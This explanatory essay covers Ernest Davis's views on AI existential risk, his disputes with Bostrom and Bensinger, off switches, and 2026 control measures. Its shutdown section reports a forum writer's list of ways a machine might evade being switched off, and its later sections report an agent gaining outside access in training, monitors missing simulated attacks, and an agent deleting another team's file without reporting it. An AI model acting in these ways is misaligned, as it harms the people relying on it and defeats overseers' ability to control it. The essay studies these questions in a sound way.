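# Ernest Davis on existential risk from AI

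## Who is Ernest Davis, and why did he think superintelligence was not near?

Ernest Davis is a professor of computer science at New York University (NYU). NYU's *Faculty Profile* lists his research interests as artificial intelligence, knowledge representation and automated commonsense reasoning. Knowledge representation means writing down what people know in a form that a program can use. Commonsense reasoning means drawing the conclusions about objects, people and events that humans draw without effort, for instance that a cup with a hole in the bottom will leak. According to his curriculum vitae, Davis studied mathematics at MIT, joined NYU in 1983 and received his doctorate from Yale in 1984. He published a book on representing commonsense knowledge in 1990. Since 2013 he has often written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for newspapers, magazines and journals, and they published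 the book *Rebooting AI* in 2019.

Davis is also part of the debate about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who expect such a risk from AI usually have in mind a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Human-level AI is a lower bar, since it only has to match people across the whole range of mental tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster still falls well short of that bar because it can do only one of those tasks.

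### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for alarm in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Davis's (2014) review of the book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Bostrom begins by arguing that AI will very likely reach human intelligence sooner or later. Soon afterwards, probably within a few years and quite possibly within hours or minutes, it will become immensely more intelligent than people, and it may then come to dominate the earth. This could end badly even if the machine has no malice. In a blog piece published by Oxford University Press (2014), Bostrom imagines a superintelligent agent that wants to maximise the number of paperclips. It might eliminate humans because they could switch it off and so stop it making paperclips, and it might use the atoms in their bodies as material. Bostrom thinks most possible final goals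 would have similar implications, so the task is to find a goal that would truly benefit humanity and a way to build the first superintelligence with that goal. Researchers call the general problem of an AI system pursuing aims that its makers or users did not want misalignment.

Davis called the opening chapters of Bostrom's book, on the possible paths to superintelligence, the best survey of the material he had seen. But he disputed that more intelligence must bring matching power and that ethics would be especially hard to give a machine. Bostrom gave no date for the arrival of superintelligence. Davis had already written about the timing in an essay he drafted in October 2013, before the book appeared.

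### What AI could do in 2013

Espen Andersen, an editor at the magazine *ACM Ubiquity*, commissioned Davis's essay for a set of articles on the "singularity", the supposed point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change the world beyond recognition. Andersen (2014) explains in *ACM Ubiquity's Singularity Symposium* that he could not get a clear account of whether or when it would happen, so he asked several people for their views. The magazine published the essay in October 2014.

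In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis (2013) admits that his first reaction to the invitation was "I fervently pray that I don't live to see it." He then sets this wish aside and discusses only what he knows professionally. He defines AI as the study of getting computers to do things that people do easily, often without conscious thought, but that are extremely hard to program. His chief examples are vision, understanding language and what he calls real-world reasoning, which includes common sense and simple scientific thinking. He concedes that this definition is unfair to computers because it picks out the tasks that are hard for them. But he thinks it fair to ask how far these abilities have progressed, since they would be an asset to any superintelligent machine.

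Some were already far along. Davis lists good results in reading printed text, automated dictation (an error rate of 1 to 5% under favourable conditions), web search and certain kinds of medical image analysis. He used papers from the top research conferences of 2010 and 2011 to show how much remained. Two measures recur in these papers, precision (the share of a program's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the true cases that it finds).

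One program sorted pictures of birds into ducks, herons, hawks, owls and songbirds, with a precision of about 40%. A second program searched a collection of images for those that matched a short phrase. When it was set to find half of the true matches, all the pictures it returned for a horse and rider jumping were correct, as were about 85% of those for a person on a bicycle, but fewer than 5% of those for a person or a dog lying on a sofa. A third program identified whether two phrases in a text refer to the same thing. Its results ranged from 90% precision and 82% recall down to 50% precision and 40% recall, depending on the kind of text and the grammar involved.

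The last of his examples is event extraction, which means picking out from news articles what happened and to whom. Given the sentence "Bob Cole was killed in France today", a program should recognise a death from the word "killed", find "Bob Cole" and "France", and label the one as victim and the other as place. The researchers scored their system with the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

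F = 2PR / (P + R)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program cannot get a high score by being cautious or by guessing wildly. Across 33 types of event, the system scored 56.9% for spotting the word that signals the event, 43.8% for finding the people and places involved, and 39.0% for labelling their roles. Davis says people do all this with essentially 100% accuracy.

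These figures date from before deep neural networks became dominant in both vision and language processing, and they describe nothing that anyone would use today. They do explain why a specialist writing in 2013 thought AI still had a very long way to go. Davis added that open-ended tasks, such as watching a film or reading a short story and answering questions about it, were out of reach even as research projects, because nobody could have meaningfully measured the degree of success.

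### The eclipse and the pitcher

Davis thought real-world reasoning was even harder. His example was Wolfram Alpha, a system that combines a vast store of data with computational methods and accepts questions in ordinary English. It could calculate within seconds how far Jupiter was from Mars on July 16, 1604, but it could not answer whether a lunar eclipse is ever followed by a solar eclipse the next day, which Davis considered a much simpler question.

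The answer is no, and anyone who knows roughly what eclipses are can work it out. In a solar eclipse the Moon passes between the Sun and the Earth, and in a lunar eclipse the Earth passes between the Sun and the Moon, so the Moon must be on opposite sides of the Earth for the two. According to ESA's *Predicting eclipses with lunar nodes* (2026), solar eclipses happen only at new moon and lunar eclipses only around full moon. The Moon goes round the Earth in 27.3 days, so it needs about two weeks to get from one position to the other, and a single day is far too short. In 2026, for example, a lunar eclipse on 3 March follows a solar eclipse on 17 February, and a lunar eclipse on 28 August follows a solar eclipse on 12 August.

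Davis points out that Wolfram Alpha's database had all the facts and formulas needed to answer this question, but the question concerns every date at once. A program can calculate where the Moon stood on any given night and still be unable to conclude that something never happens, because that requires an argument from what an eclipse is. It also requires recognizing which facts are irrelevant, such as the tilt of the Moon's orbit, which explains why eclipses do not come every month but has no bearing on this question. Davis thought Wolfram Alpha's engineers could add other kinds of astronomical question in a few hours' work, but that extending it to questions like this one would be difficult, and probably impossible for practical purposes.

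Everyday life was worse. Davis asks the reader to suppose that someone pours milk from a bottle into a pitcher, and the pitcher overflows. Which is bigger, the bottle or the pitcher? Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

- The milk came out of the bottle, so its volume V was no more than the bottle's capacity B.
- Pouring does not change the volume of the milk.
- A container overflows when it receives more than it can hold, so V was greater than the pitcher's capacity P.
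- Hence P < V ≤ B, and the bottle is bigger.

Even this leaves things out. The conclusion fails if the pitcher already had milk in it or was standing at a slant. "Bigger" has to refer to capacity, since a thin pitcher may be taller than the bottle but hold less. Listeners assume all of this without being told.

Davis knew from his own research how much work lies behind such an inference. In *Pouring Liquids*, Davis (2010) set out to prove in formal logic that liquid will flow from a tilted pitcher into a pail. Engineers can simulate flowing liquid very accurately, but their methods need the exact shapes of the containers, which a person watching someone pour neither has nor needs. Davis therefore wrote axioms that work from partial descriptions: both vessels hold water, the spout is above the pail, and someone tilts the pitcher until the space below the spout is too small for the liquid in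 it. The proof filled a separate appendix. The theory still left out mixtures, pressure and viscosity, among other things, and it gave wrong predictions for liquid running down a channel. It could not have handled another question in the singularity essay, whether one can safely drink a glass of milk that may have bleach in it, because bleach in milk is a mixture.

### Winograd schemas

Understanding ordinary sentences also takes this kind of common sense. Davis gives the example "I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full," where "it" means the cup. If the last word were "empty," "it" would mean the bottle. The grammar is the same in both versions, so to tell which one "it" means, a reader has to know that pouring empties one container and fills the other.

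A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema. The two sentences differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to, and working out the referent takes common sense. The schema is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed using a collection of schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. The program sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to. Pairing the sentences defeats shortcuts such as always linking a pronoun to the nearest noun before it. A program that did this would answer "the cup" for both versions of the milk sentence and be right once, so over many schemas it would score about 50%, the same as guessing. The designers also excluded pairs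 that word associations could settle. For example, "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is unsuitable because pills cannot be pregnant.

Davis wrote most of the published schemas. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that he spent an hour a day on them for a month in the summer of 2010, writing a steady three an hour. The only formal contest took place in 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report on the challenge's web page that four entrants attempted a first round of 60 related pronoun problems from literary texts. The best got 58% right, too low for the contest to go on to the schemas themselves. By 2019, programs built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, were scoring above 90% on the schemas.

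### From the gaps to the forecast

Weak common sense mattered to Davis because he thought it held back everything else in AI. His example from vision is a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen, in which the sink looks like a flat metal plate. Viewers recognize it as a sink because there is a faucet above it and because kitchen counters usually have sinks. Almost all the language programs that worked well in 2013 needed only individual words and short phrases. Search engines matched the words of a query to the words of a page. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy*, found sentences that fitted the form of the clue. Davis admired the discovery that a machine could win *Jeopardy* that way, but he did not expect the method to work for understanding text in general.

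He also argued that accuracy on such tasks tends to climb for a while and then plateau, often well below 100%. After that, a 3% gain, by which he means going from 60% to 62%, takes months of labour, half a dozen new machine learning techniques, a vast new data set and immense computing power. A 10% gain would be "spectacular". This part of his case has the least evidence behind it. The conference results all come from a single period, so they cannot show that accuracy has stopped improving. Davis was reporting the experience of people in his field, who he said took these limits as given. And a plateau reached with one family of methods is little evidence of what a new family might do.

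Davis acknowledged that a conceptual breakthrough might transform the field, and said he knew no way to estimate how likely one was. Without a breakthrough, he thought it very unlikely that more computing power, more data and gradual improvement of existing techniques would bring a radical change. He called this a debatable opinion.

Davis had some sympathy with the idea that machines might become superintelligent without first acquiring human-like abilities. Bees that judged people by their skill at finding pollen would not think much of them, and a superintelligent computer might have as little use for human language as people have for finding pollen. But he thought such a machine would have to understand the physical world, since most visions of the singularity involve mastery of science and technology. In his view, a machine that cannot see why a solar and a lunar eclipse never fall on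 consecutive days does not understand science.

Davis wrote less about the other routes. A machine with powerful general intelligence might work out vision and language for itself, or a less intelligent one might first make itself smarter and then do so. Davis had seen nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that anyone was close to this or heading towards it. Scientists might instead emulate a human brain on a computer and then make the copy faster or larger. He thought computing power was perhaps nearly sufficient for that but neuroscience was not, and he judged the prospect possible but not at all imminent. The rapid rise that Bostrom described depends on these mechanisms, but Davis discussed them only briefly and called this part of his essay much more conjectural than the rest.

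Davis's forecast was guarded. He saw little justification for believing that the limitations would *not* be overcome "in the next couple of decades", and even less for believing that they would be. Counting from the 2013 draft, that period ends around 2033. He leaned towards the slower outcome, but he gave no probability and nowhere said that human-level AI is impossible. He compared the attempt to reach it with fusion reactors and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, as a gamble with long odds and a very large prize.

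## Would greater intelligence give a machine power that people could not check?

Apart from his doubts about timing, Davis considered what a superintelligence could do if one did arrive. He did so in his review of Bostrom's book, which he finished in October 2014 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. Davis admired the book's opening chapters, which cover AI, genetic changes to humans, and links between brains and computers. His objections begin where Bostrom turns to the dangers.

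According to Davis, Bostrom assumes that intelligence is one quantity with practically no upper limit, that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power, and that enough intelligence makes a machine almost omnipotent. Davis rejects all of these assumptions. If he is right, people could build a machine far more intelligent than themselves and still keep it in check.

Rob Bensinger replied to Davis in February 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence. He called Davis's review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's core assumptions he had seen, but thought Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent, and his argument does not require either, since humans have a decisive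 advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had already gone through the review in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* and found no significant misrepresentation.

Bensinger's complaint is only partly fair. Davis explains in a footnote that he means a quantity limited only by the size of the universe. On omnipotence, he could quote Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and pandemics, or at least make them survivable.

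### Intelligence as a single number

Bostrom's case for a rapid rise rests on a simple equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the machine does all the work on itself, with an effort proportional to its intelligence I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence increases at a rate of kI for some constant k, so it grows exponentially. But if improvements get harder and recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel out, and intelligence grows at a steady pace without an explosion.

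Davis expected Bostrom to say that treating intelligence as a single number is a simplification. Davis objected that Bostrom's conclusion, and especially his expectation that machines will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence, depends on that simplification. Processing speed, brain size and memory can be measured, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and they do not seem to explain why some people are cleverer than others.

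Davis accepted Bostrom's point, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny next to the gap between a man and a mouse. But he did not think it followed that AI would need much longer to get from mouse to man than from an average man to Einstein. Because minds like Einstein's are rare, scientists know less about what made him exceptional than about the thinking that all people share, so the smaller gap could take longer to close. Bensinger, by contrast, argued that if the random shuffling of genes in a single generation can produce a mind like Einstein's, deliberate engineering should be able to go much further.

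Bensinger had a good answer to the objection about putting intelligence on a single scale. Bostrom offered his equations only as illustrations, and wrote that one could represent a mind's abilities in many dimensions instead. Bostrom also pointed out that if a machine had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, since it might be good at IQ tests and little else. Bensinger preferred the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which does not mention intelligence. In that version, people may build systems that program better than people do. Those systems could then build still better programmers, and if programming ability goes along with other kinds of reasoning, the other kinds will improve sharply too.

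This argument does not rely on a single scale of intelligence, but it does not show that the rise would be fast. Bensinger himself left open whether improvements in programming would speed up or keep stalling, whether they would carry over to other abilities, and whether the process would take hours or decades. The forum writer, who thought Bostrom's chapter would have been stronger with more than one dimension, still expected a fast rise unless every ability that matters for further improvement ran into an obstacle. Davis and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how likely such obstacles are, and none of them had measurements that could settle the question.

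### The elephant and the mouse

Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans their spectacular physical power. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, and Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

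The example is a good argument against the idea that a bigger brain brings proportionately more power. It is a weaker argument against the idea that greater intelligence does so, because an elephant may be hardly better than a mouse at the planning and invention Bostrom has in mind. Davis cannot easily rule this out, since he insists that scientists have no useful measure of intelligence across animals. Bensinger uses "intelligence" to mean whatever power does not depend on an agent's strength or particular surroundings. By that definition, more intelligence brings more power almost automatically, and the dispute is over how much intelligence a machine could acquire.

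Bensinger thought a more intelligent machine could acquire far more power than any animal. The routes to greater intelligence that Bostrom describes, such as running a mind on much faster hardware, would be hard for evolution to take. Their absence from nature is therefore little evidence that they wouldn't work, and the gap between a machine and a human need not resemble the gap between any two mammals.

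### A million times faster

Davis argued that faster hardware only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, he wrote, A can do everything B can do for anyone willing to wait ten times as long.

Bensinger replied that saving time is exactly what should worry people. He quoted Bostrom's estimate that a speedup of at least a million over the human brain is physically possible. Light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Bensinger then imagined a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage over human scientists is this speed:

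- In one hour they do a million hours of thinking. A year has about 8,766 hours, so this comes to roughly 115 years.
- In one day they do a million days of thinking, or about 2,700 years.
- In three months they do about 250,000 years of thinking.

Davis's remark about waiting remains true at this speed, but people would have to wait 2,700 years to match one day of the machines' work. Even a tenfold advantage could matter a great deal among rivals. The forum writer imagined a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster, and thought the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it. The exception matters because if many companies have the potion, they keep one another in check.

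The millionfold figure, however, compares the speed of parts of brains with that of parts of computers, and a machine may need many switching operations for one step of thought. Transistors were already that fast in 2015, when no computer could think like a scientist at any speed. The figure describes what physics permits and doesn't predict what engineers will achieve.

Science also takes more than thinking. Bensinger conceded in a note that if a breakthrough first requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build it may limit progress more than the speed of thought does. Humans would then find it easier to monitor and regulate the machine. How much this matters is easy to work out. If a project needs T years of thinking and E years of building and experiment, and a machine thinks s times as fast as people do, the project takes

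T/s + E

years. Take a ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. With s at a million, the thinking shrinks to about five minutes but the experiments still take a year. The project goes ten times faster, a long way short of a million times. A clever machine might of course need fewer experiments, or run many of them at once. In pure mathematics E is close to zero and speed counts almost in full, whereas in medicine or heavy engineering it counts for much less. Taking over the world would require a good deal of physical work, which is a point for Davis. But a tenfold gain in many fields at once would still be an enormous advantage, and Davis's ten-times-faster machine does nothing to show otherwise.

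### The genius in the village

Davis returned to the subject in August 2019, when Robert Long interviewed him for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and to some extent to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the idea that "if you're smart enough you get to be God." He thought this was simply wrong. Davis argued that if you put a genius from 2019 into a Neolithic village, the villagers can kill him, however intelligent and knowledgeable he is.

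Long mentioned a reply to the review in which someone goes back to Roman times and gains power just by knowing things the Romans did not. Davis had missed the reply or forgotten it, and Long had misremembered it, according to a note to the transcript. In Bensinger's reply, the traveller goes back a thousand years with any modern knowledge *and technology* he wants, and could then conceivably reach a dominant level of wealth and power.

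The two stories end differently mainly because of what the traveller brings. Davis's genius has only his mind, while Bensinger's traveller could pack a machine gun. A new AI system would be like the genius in having no weapons or factories of its own. But the villagers stop the genius by killing one man, and a program can run as many copies in many places. The AI system would also start out in a world where anyone with money and an internet connection can hire people and order goods. Davis shows that intelligence alone does not guarantee power, which is a fair reply to talk of omnipotence, but his argument gives little reassurance about a machine that has time to gather resources before anyone sees it as a threat.

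### The hidden switch

Davis's practical answer to such a machine was an off switch. He wrote in 2014 that every machine should have an accessible one, and that a machine with any tendency toward self-preservation should have one it cannot block. He thought this very easy because people build the machines. They can put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a certain signal or, for "something more dramatic", sets off a small grenade. The robot probably could not find out how the device works and certainly could not stop it from working. Davis also wanted well-understood conventional programs to run anything with great physical power, such as the electricity grid or nuclear weapons.

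In the AI Impacts interview, Davis still thought it "not really all that difficult" to build an AI that people can turn off, but he made two exceptions. People may have given the system a job where turning it off would do too much harm, such as controlling a power grid that does not work without it. Malicious people may also deliberately build a machine that nobody can turn off. He added that neither danger requires superintelligence.

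Bensinger mentioned shutdown buttons only briefly. He thought they would have to be combined with solutions to two other problems: corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction from people, and stability, which means that it keeps its safeguards when it rewrites itself. Bostrom's paperclip maker shows why, because it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Its builders would be relying on a device that the machine is trying to defeat.

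The forum writer listed ways a machine might avoid being switched off. It could behave well until it had found the switch, had built a second AI without one, or could kill everyone before they reached the switch. It could also wait until the world's infrastructure depended on it so heavily that switching it off was unthinkable. Davis's power grid example involves the same kind of dependence, but here the machine creates it on purpose. Most of these schemes require abilities that Davis doubts a machine would have. They still expose a gap in his proposal, because a device that the machine cannot block is useless if nobody sends the signal.

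### Stopping a model in 2026

The strongest AI systems today have no single body where people could hide a grenade. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can turn off individual servers, but strong systems run across many computers, so no single switch can shut them down.

After some of its models broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) how it tries to control its models from training to release. One of these controls is a central system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, is connected to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Output also stops if the system goes down. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the halt takes place in the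 infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Research jobs can be very large. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

This is much like the cut-off Davis had in mind, which works from outside the program it stops. It supports his view that engineers can build one, at least for models on a company's own computers. Knowing when to use it is harder. On 20 September 2026, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had got a connection to the outside, and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that. Earlier that month, The Next Web (2026) had reported that OpenAI's rule for such alerts was to pause the activity unless staff could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

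Monitoring can also miss attacks entirely. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, 20 were never caught and only eight were caught every time. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

OpenAI could bear the cost of stopping, Davis's first exception, in September. It halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. Shutting down a model that customers or public services depend on every hour would be a much harder decision.

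A malicious builder is a harder case, because OpenAI's system covers only OpenAI's own research jobs. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the secretary of homeland security have a model switched off after certain incidents, but in September it was still in committee, according to The Next Web. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid authorization. This comes closest to Davis's hidden device, because the cut-off would be in the hardware and not depend on the builder's good will. Axios notes that today's versions of the mechanism would need hardening against tampering, and that countries would have to agree to put it in all cutting-edge AI chips.

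Davis had foreseen in 2014 that a malicious builder might give a superintelligence control of its own off switch, and he did not claim that the switch would help in that case. For this reason, he had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, in the spirit of the Asilomar guidelines that biologists drew up for work on recombinant DNA. He added that such rules would not need to affect any actual research in the foreseeable future.

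## Is the main danger wrong goals, or bad design and misuse?

An off switch is a last resort, for a machine that has already begun to do something terrible. Davis thought people could also build a machine that would never begin to. In his 2014 review, he called getting a machine to understand ethics as people now do "one of the easier problems facing AI", whereas Bostrom considered it a challenge for some of the next generation's best mathematicians.

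Bostrom argued that programming ethics would be nearly hopeless because programmers would have to define every moral term in code, down to operations on single memory registers. Davis thought this sounded like the 1960s arguments against machine intelligence itself, when people asked how anything so complicated could come out of a device that only manipulates registers. He also thought Bostrom was inconsistent to use the complexity of computer vision to illustrate the difficulty while assuming that researchers will solve vision, a central problem in AI.

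### From knowing morality to following it

Davis's argument starts from Bostrom's own claim that a superintelligence would be superb at manipulating people:

- To manipulate people well, a machine has to know what they consider moral. If it came across as completely amoral, it would be at a great disadvantage.
- So a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes would understand human morality.
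- Once it understands morality, getting it to behave morally should pose no special technical difficulty.

The last step of Davis's argument is the weak one. A con man understands very well what his victims consider moral, and uses it against them. Bensinger made this objection in his reply for MIRI, arguing that an AI could come to understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. Davis had claimed only that the machine's builders could make it moral, not that it would become moral by itself. But his opponents think nobody knows how the builders would do that.

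By 2019 he was relying more on common sense. He told AI Impacts that he and Marcus argue in *Rebooting AI* that any intelligence comparable to a human's will need it. He said a machine with common sense will realize that there is no point in turning the world into paperclips, or in committing mass murder to fetch the milk (an example he took from Stuart Russell). But that depends on the machine's goal. Common sense rules out murder if the machine is trying to do what the person who asked for milk had in mind, but a machine trying only to get milk would have reason to avoid murder only because it would bring the police.

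Davis also treats common sense as something a machine either has or lacks as a whole. A machine can learn that people condemn arson in much the same way it learns that fire burns, because both are facts about the world and getting either wrong leads to bad predictions. But without making any prediction error, a machine that knows both facts can still commit arson. Its builders have to train it not to, and a method that teaches facts very well could be poor at that.

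Bensinger's other objection is that progress is harder to judge in ethics than in vision. Researchers can easily tell whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but people disagree about the right answers in ethics. A robot with poor eyesight bumps into things and its makers fix it, whereas one with poor morals may work just as well as one with good morals. Developers might even build a blind AI and ask it to solve vision for them. They could not safely ask an AI that lacked ethics to solve ethics, because they could not tell whether its answer was honest. This is a good reply to Davis's comparison with vision, because it explains why vision could be solved without ethics being solved too.

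### The admirable dead

Davis suggested that the builders choose a collection of admirable people, now dead, whose biographies the machine has read on the web, and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people must be dead because, if they were alive, Bostrom would predict that the machine would manipulate their preferences. Davis liked the rule because it resembles one of the ways people acquire a moral sense and is easy to explain. He also thought it unlikely to lead to some bizarre conclusion, because it is fairly solidly grounded.

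The rule forbids certain plans but does not set the machine's goals. If the collection has twenty people, a plan fails when at least eleven of them would have seriously disapproved of it. A single eccentric therefore cannot block something harmless, and mild distaste does not count. Turning the galaxy into paperclips would fail with almost any choice of people. Davis offered the rule as a minimum standard to keep a machine from exterminating or enslaving people, not as a guide to everyday decisions or a contribution to moral philosophy. He conceded that it was impossible to implement until AI had a very powerful understanding, and thought the same was true of all Bostrom's solutions.

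New technology makes the rule harder to apply. To judge a plan to alter mosquito genes, the machine has to guess what someone who died in 1850 would have thought after learning what a gene is. The answer may depend on how the machine explains genes, which brings back some of the manipulation that Davis wanted to prevent by choosing people who were already dead.

Bensinger found the idea interesting and noted that Bostrom, too, wants to tie a machine's values to something fixed at a particular time. But he saw a dilemma, and used Gandhi as his example. If programmers write the rule before they have a capable AI, they must define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, and may get them wrong. If they wait until the AI can work out the meaning for them, they need other safeguards in place by then. Large language models take instructions in plain English, so defining the words is now a much less serious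 problem, but the other safeguards are still needed.

Davis expected Bostrom to find the rule inadequate, because Bostrom wants a superintelligence to discover a better morality than people have now. Davis thought this unnecessary and very dangerous. The machine might conclude, like the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are vermin, and replace them with a worthier species. Even if the true theory of morality required this, he wrote, people would be entitled to object and do their best to prevent it. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that considered for itself what is moral.

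The date 1700 is an awkward choice, since many people admired at the time accepted slavery, and a machine that followed their morals might well enslave people. The protection therefore depends heavily on who chooses the admirable dead. Davis's main point still holds, because people can examine and debate a list of names before they switch the machine on, which they can't do with a morality that nobody has discovered yet.

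In the 2019 interview, Davis recalled a critic who had asked how anyone could expect to solve ethical problems in AI that philosophers had not solved in 2,000 years. He answered that nobody needs the ultimate solution, and that machines only have to understand ethics well enough that they "don't do spectacularly foolish and evil things". The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly argues that if the goal is an AI that follows instructions safely, its motives can be somewhat wrong without disaster. The essay grants that even minor flaws could matter in a system that pursues its own long-term aims extremely hard, the kind of system Bostrom has in mind.

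Davis sets a low standard for machines, but a machine has to meet it every time. A person who commits murder on only one day in a thousand is still a murderer. It is therefore much easier to show that a machine understands why it should not exterminate people than to show that it will never do so.

### What Davis worried about instead

Davis and Marcus set out their views on safety in "Trust", a chapter of *Rebooting AI*. Davis said that they largely agree, and he described his own views in the interview. He did not strictly rank the dangers, but he made clear which ones he took most seriously.

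| Danger | How serious Davis thought it was | What he would do about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI doing the wrong thing through inadvertence and incompetent design | A very large problem | Build in safety features and design for failure, as engineers do elsewhere |
| Bad actors using AI | Very serious | Political action |
| Insecure networked devices, such as cars that attackers could turn into weapons | Very pressing | Practical security work |
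| Autonomous weapons | Pretty urgent | Political action to keep them under control |
| Bots spreading fake news | The most urgent question in 2019 | Unclear, because of free speech |
| AI becoming a major threat by itself | Very small probability | Think about law and regulation |

Long asked how likely advanced AI was to do serious harm if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. Davis took this to mean a world without safety institutes or regulation. He thought advanced AI would then have a significant probability of being a serious threat, almost all of it from misuse. He put the probability that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within the next 200 years at less than 1%. AI could be a major problem without threatening extinction, so his estimate of existential risk from autonomous AI must have been lower still.

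As Long pointed out, a figure like this has two parts:

P(major problem) = P(such AI arrives) × P(major problem, if it arrives)

Davis did not separately estimate the chance that such AI arrives and the chance that it then causes trouble. If he thought it had an even chance of arriving within 200 years, he must have put the chance of trouble afterwards below 2%. If he thought its arrival only 10% likely, he could have put the chance of trouble as high as 10%. He expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, but that still leaves up to 150 for things to go wrong. Slow progress alone can hardly explain such a low estimate, which probably rests in large part on his confidence that people can build these machines safely.

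This confidence also explains his impatience with Russell, who proposes that machines should be unsure what people want. In a simplified example, a machine estimates a 60% chance that a plan will benefit its owner by 10 points and a 40% chance that it will harm the owner by 10 points. If the machine goes ahead, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it lets the owner, who knows whether the plan is good, stop a bad one, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, which it would not have if it were certain the plan was good.

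Davis called this kind of thing "too clever by half" and thought it did not address the real problems. He has a point, since uncertainty about human goals won't help a car that mistakes a child for a shadow. But having a machine check with its owner before doing something drastic is the sort of safety feature he recommends. He also admitted that he had not followed the work of AI companies' safety teams very closely, and he didn't doubt that much of it was good.

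### Research he would forgo

By his own account, Davis was stricter on some questions than many people who worry about superintelligence. In his view, they assume that self-replicating and self-aware robots will be built, and they try to design them safely. He thought researchers should not pursue such robots at all.

Davis draws on ecology to argue against robots that can reproduce themselves with few resources. Rabbits became a plague in Australia because they multiplied and had too few predators, and a machine could do the same without being intelligent. A superintelligent device would survive better than a simple one, but the simple one might be much cheaper to build, and its poorer survival would not matter if it copied itself fast enough.

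Davis also wanted people to avoid building any machine they had reason to suspect was conscious. Its makers would have to ask whether it was ethical to turn it off, and what else they owed it. An off switch, one of his other safety proposals, would be much less useful if pressing it might mean killing someone. He wanted programs to remain tools that people can use as they choose.

Davis was open to an early halt to AI research, and he rejected Bostrom's view that people have to accept superintelligences as part of their future and can only try to guide them. Although he thought autonomous AI very unlikely to cause a disaster, he was willing to give up more research than many people who expected one. His position is weak because it depends on everyone's restraint. Davis said he hoped people would be wise enough to avoid conscious machines, but did not know whether they would.

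### Agents that cheat

Long asked Davis what evidence would change his views on safety. Davis mentioned the possibility that certain types of AI system "inherently turned toward" malevolence or purposes of their own. He thought this wildly unlikely but called it an empirical question. Researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on a milder form of misbehaviour, reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on a task to pass an automated check.

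Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

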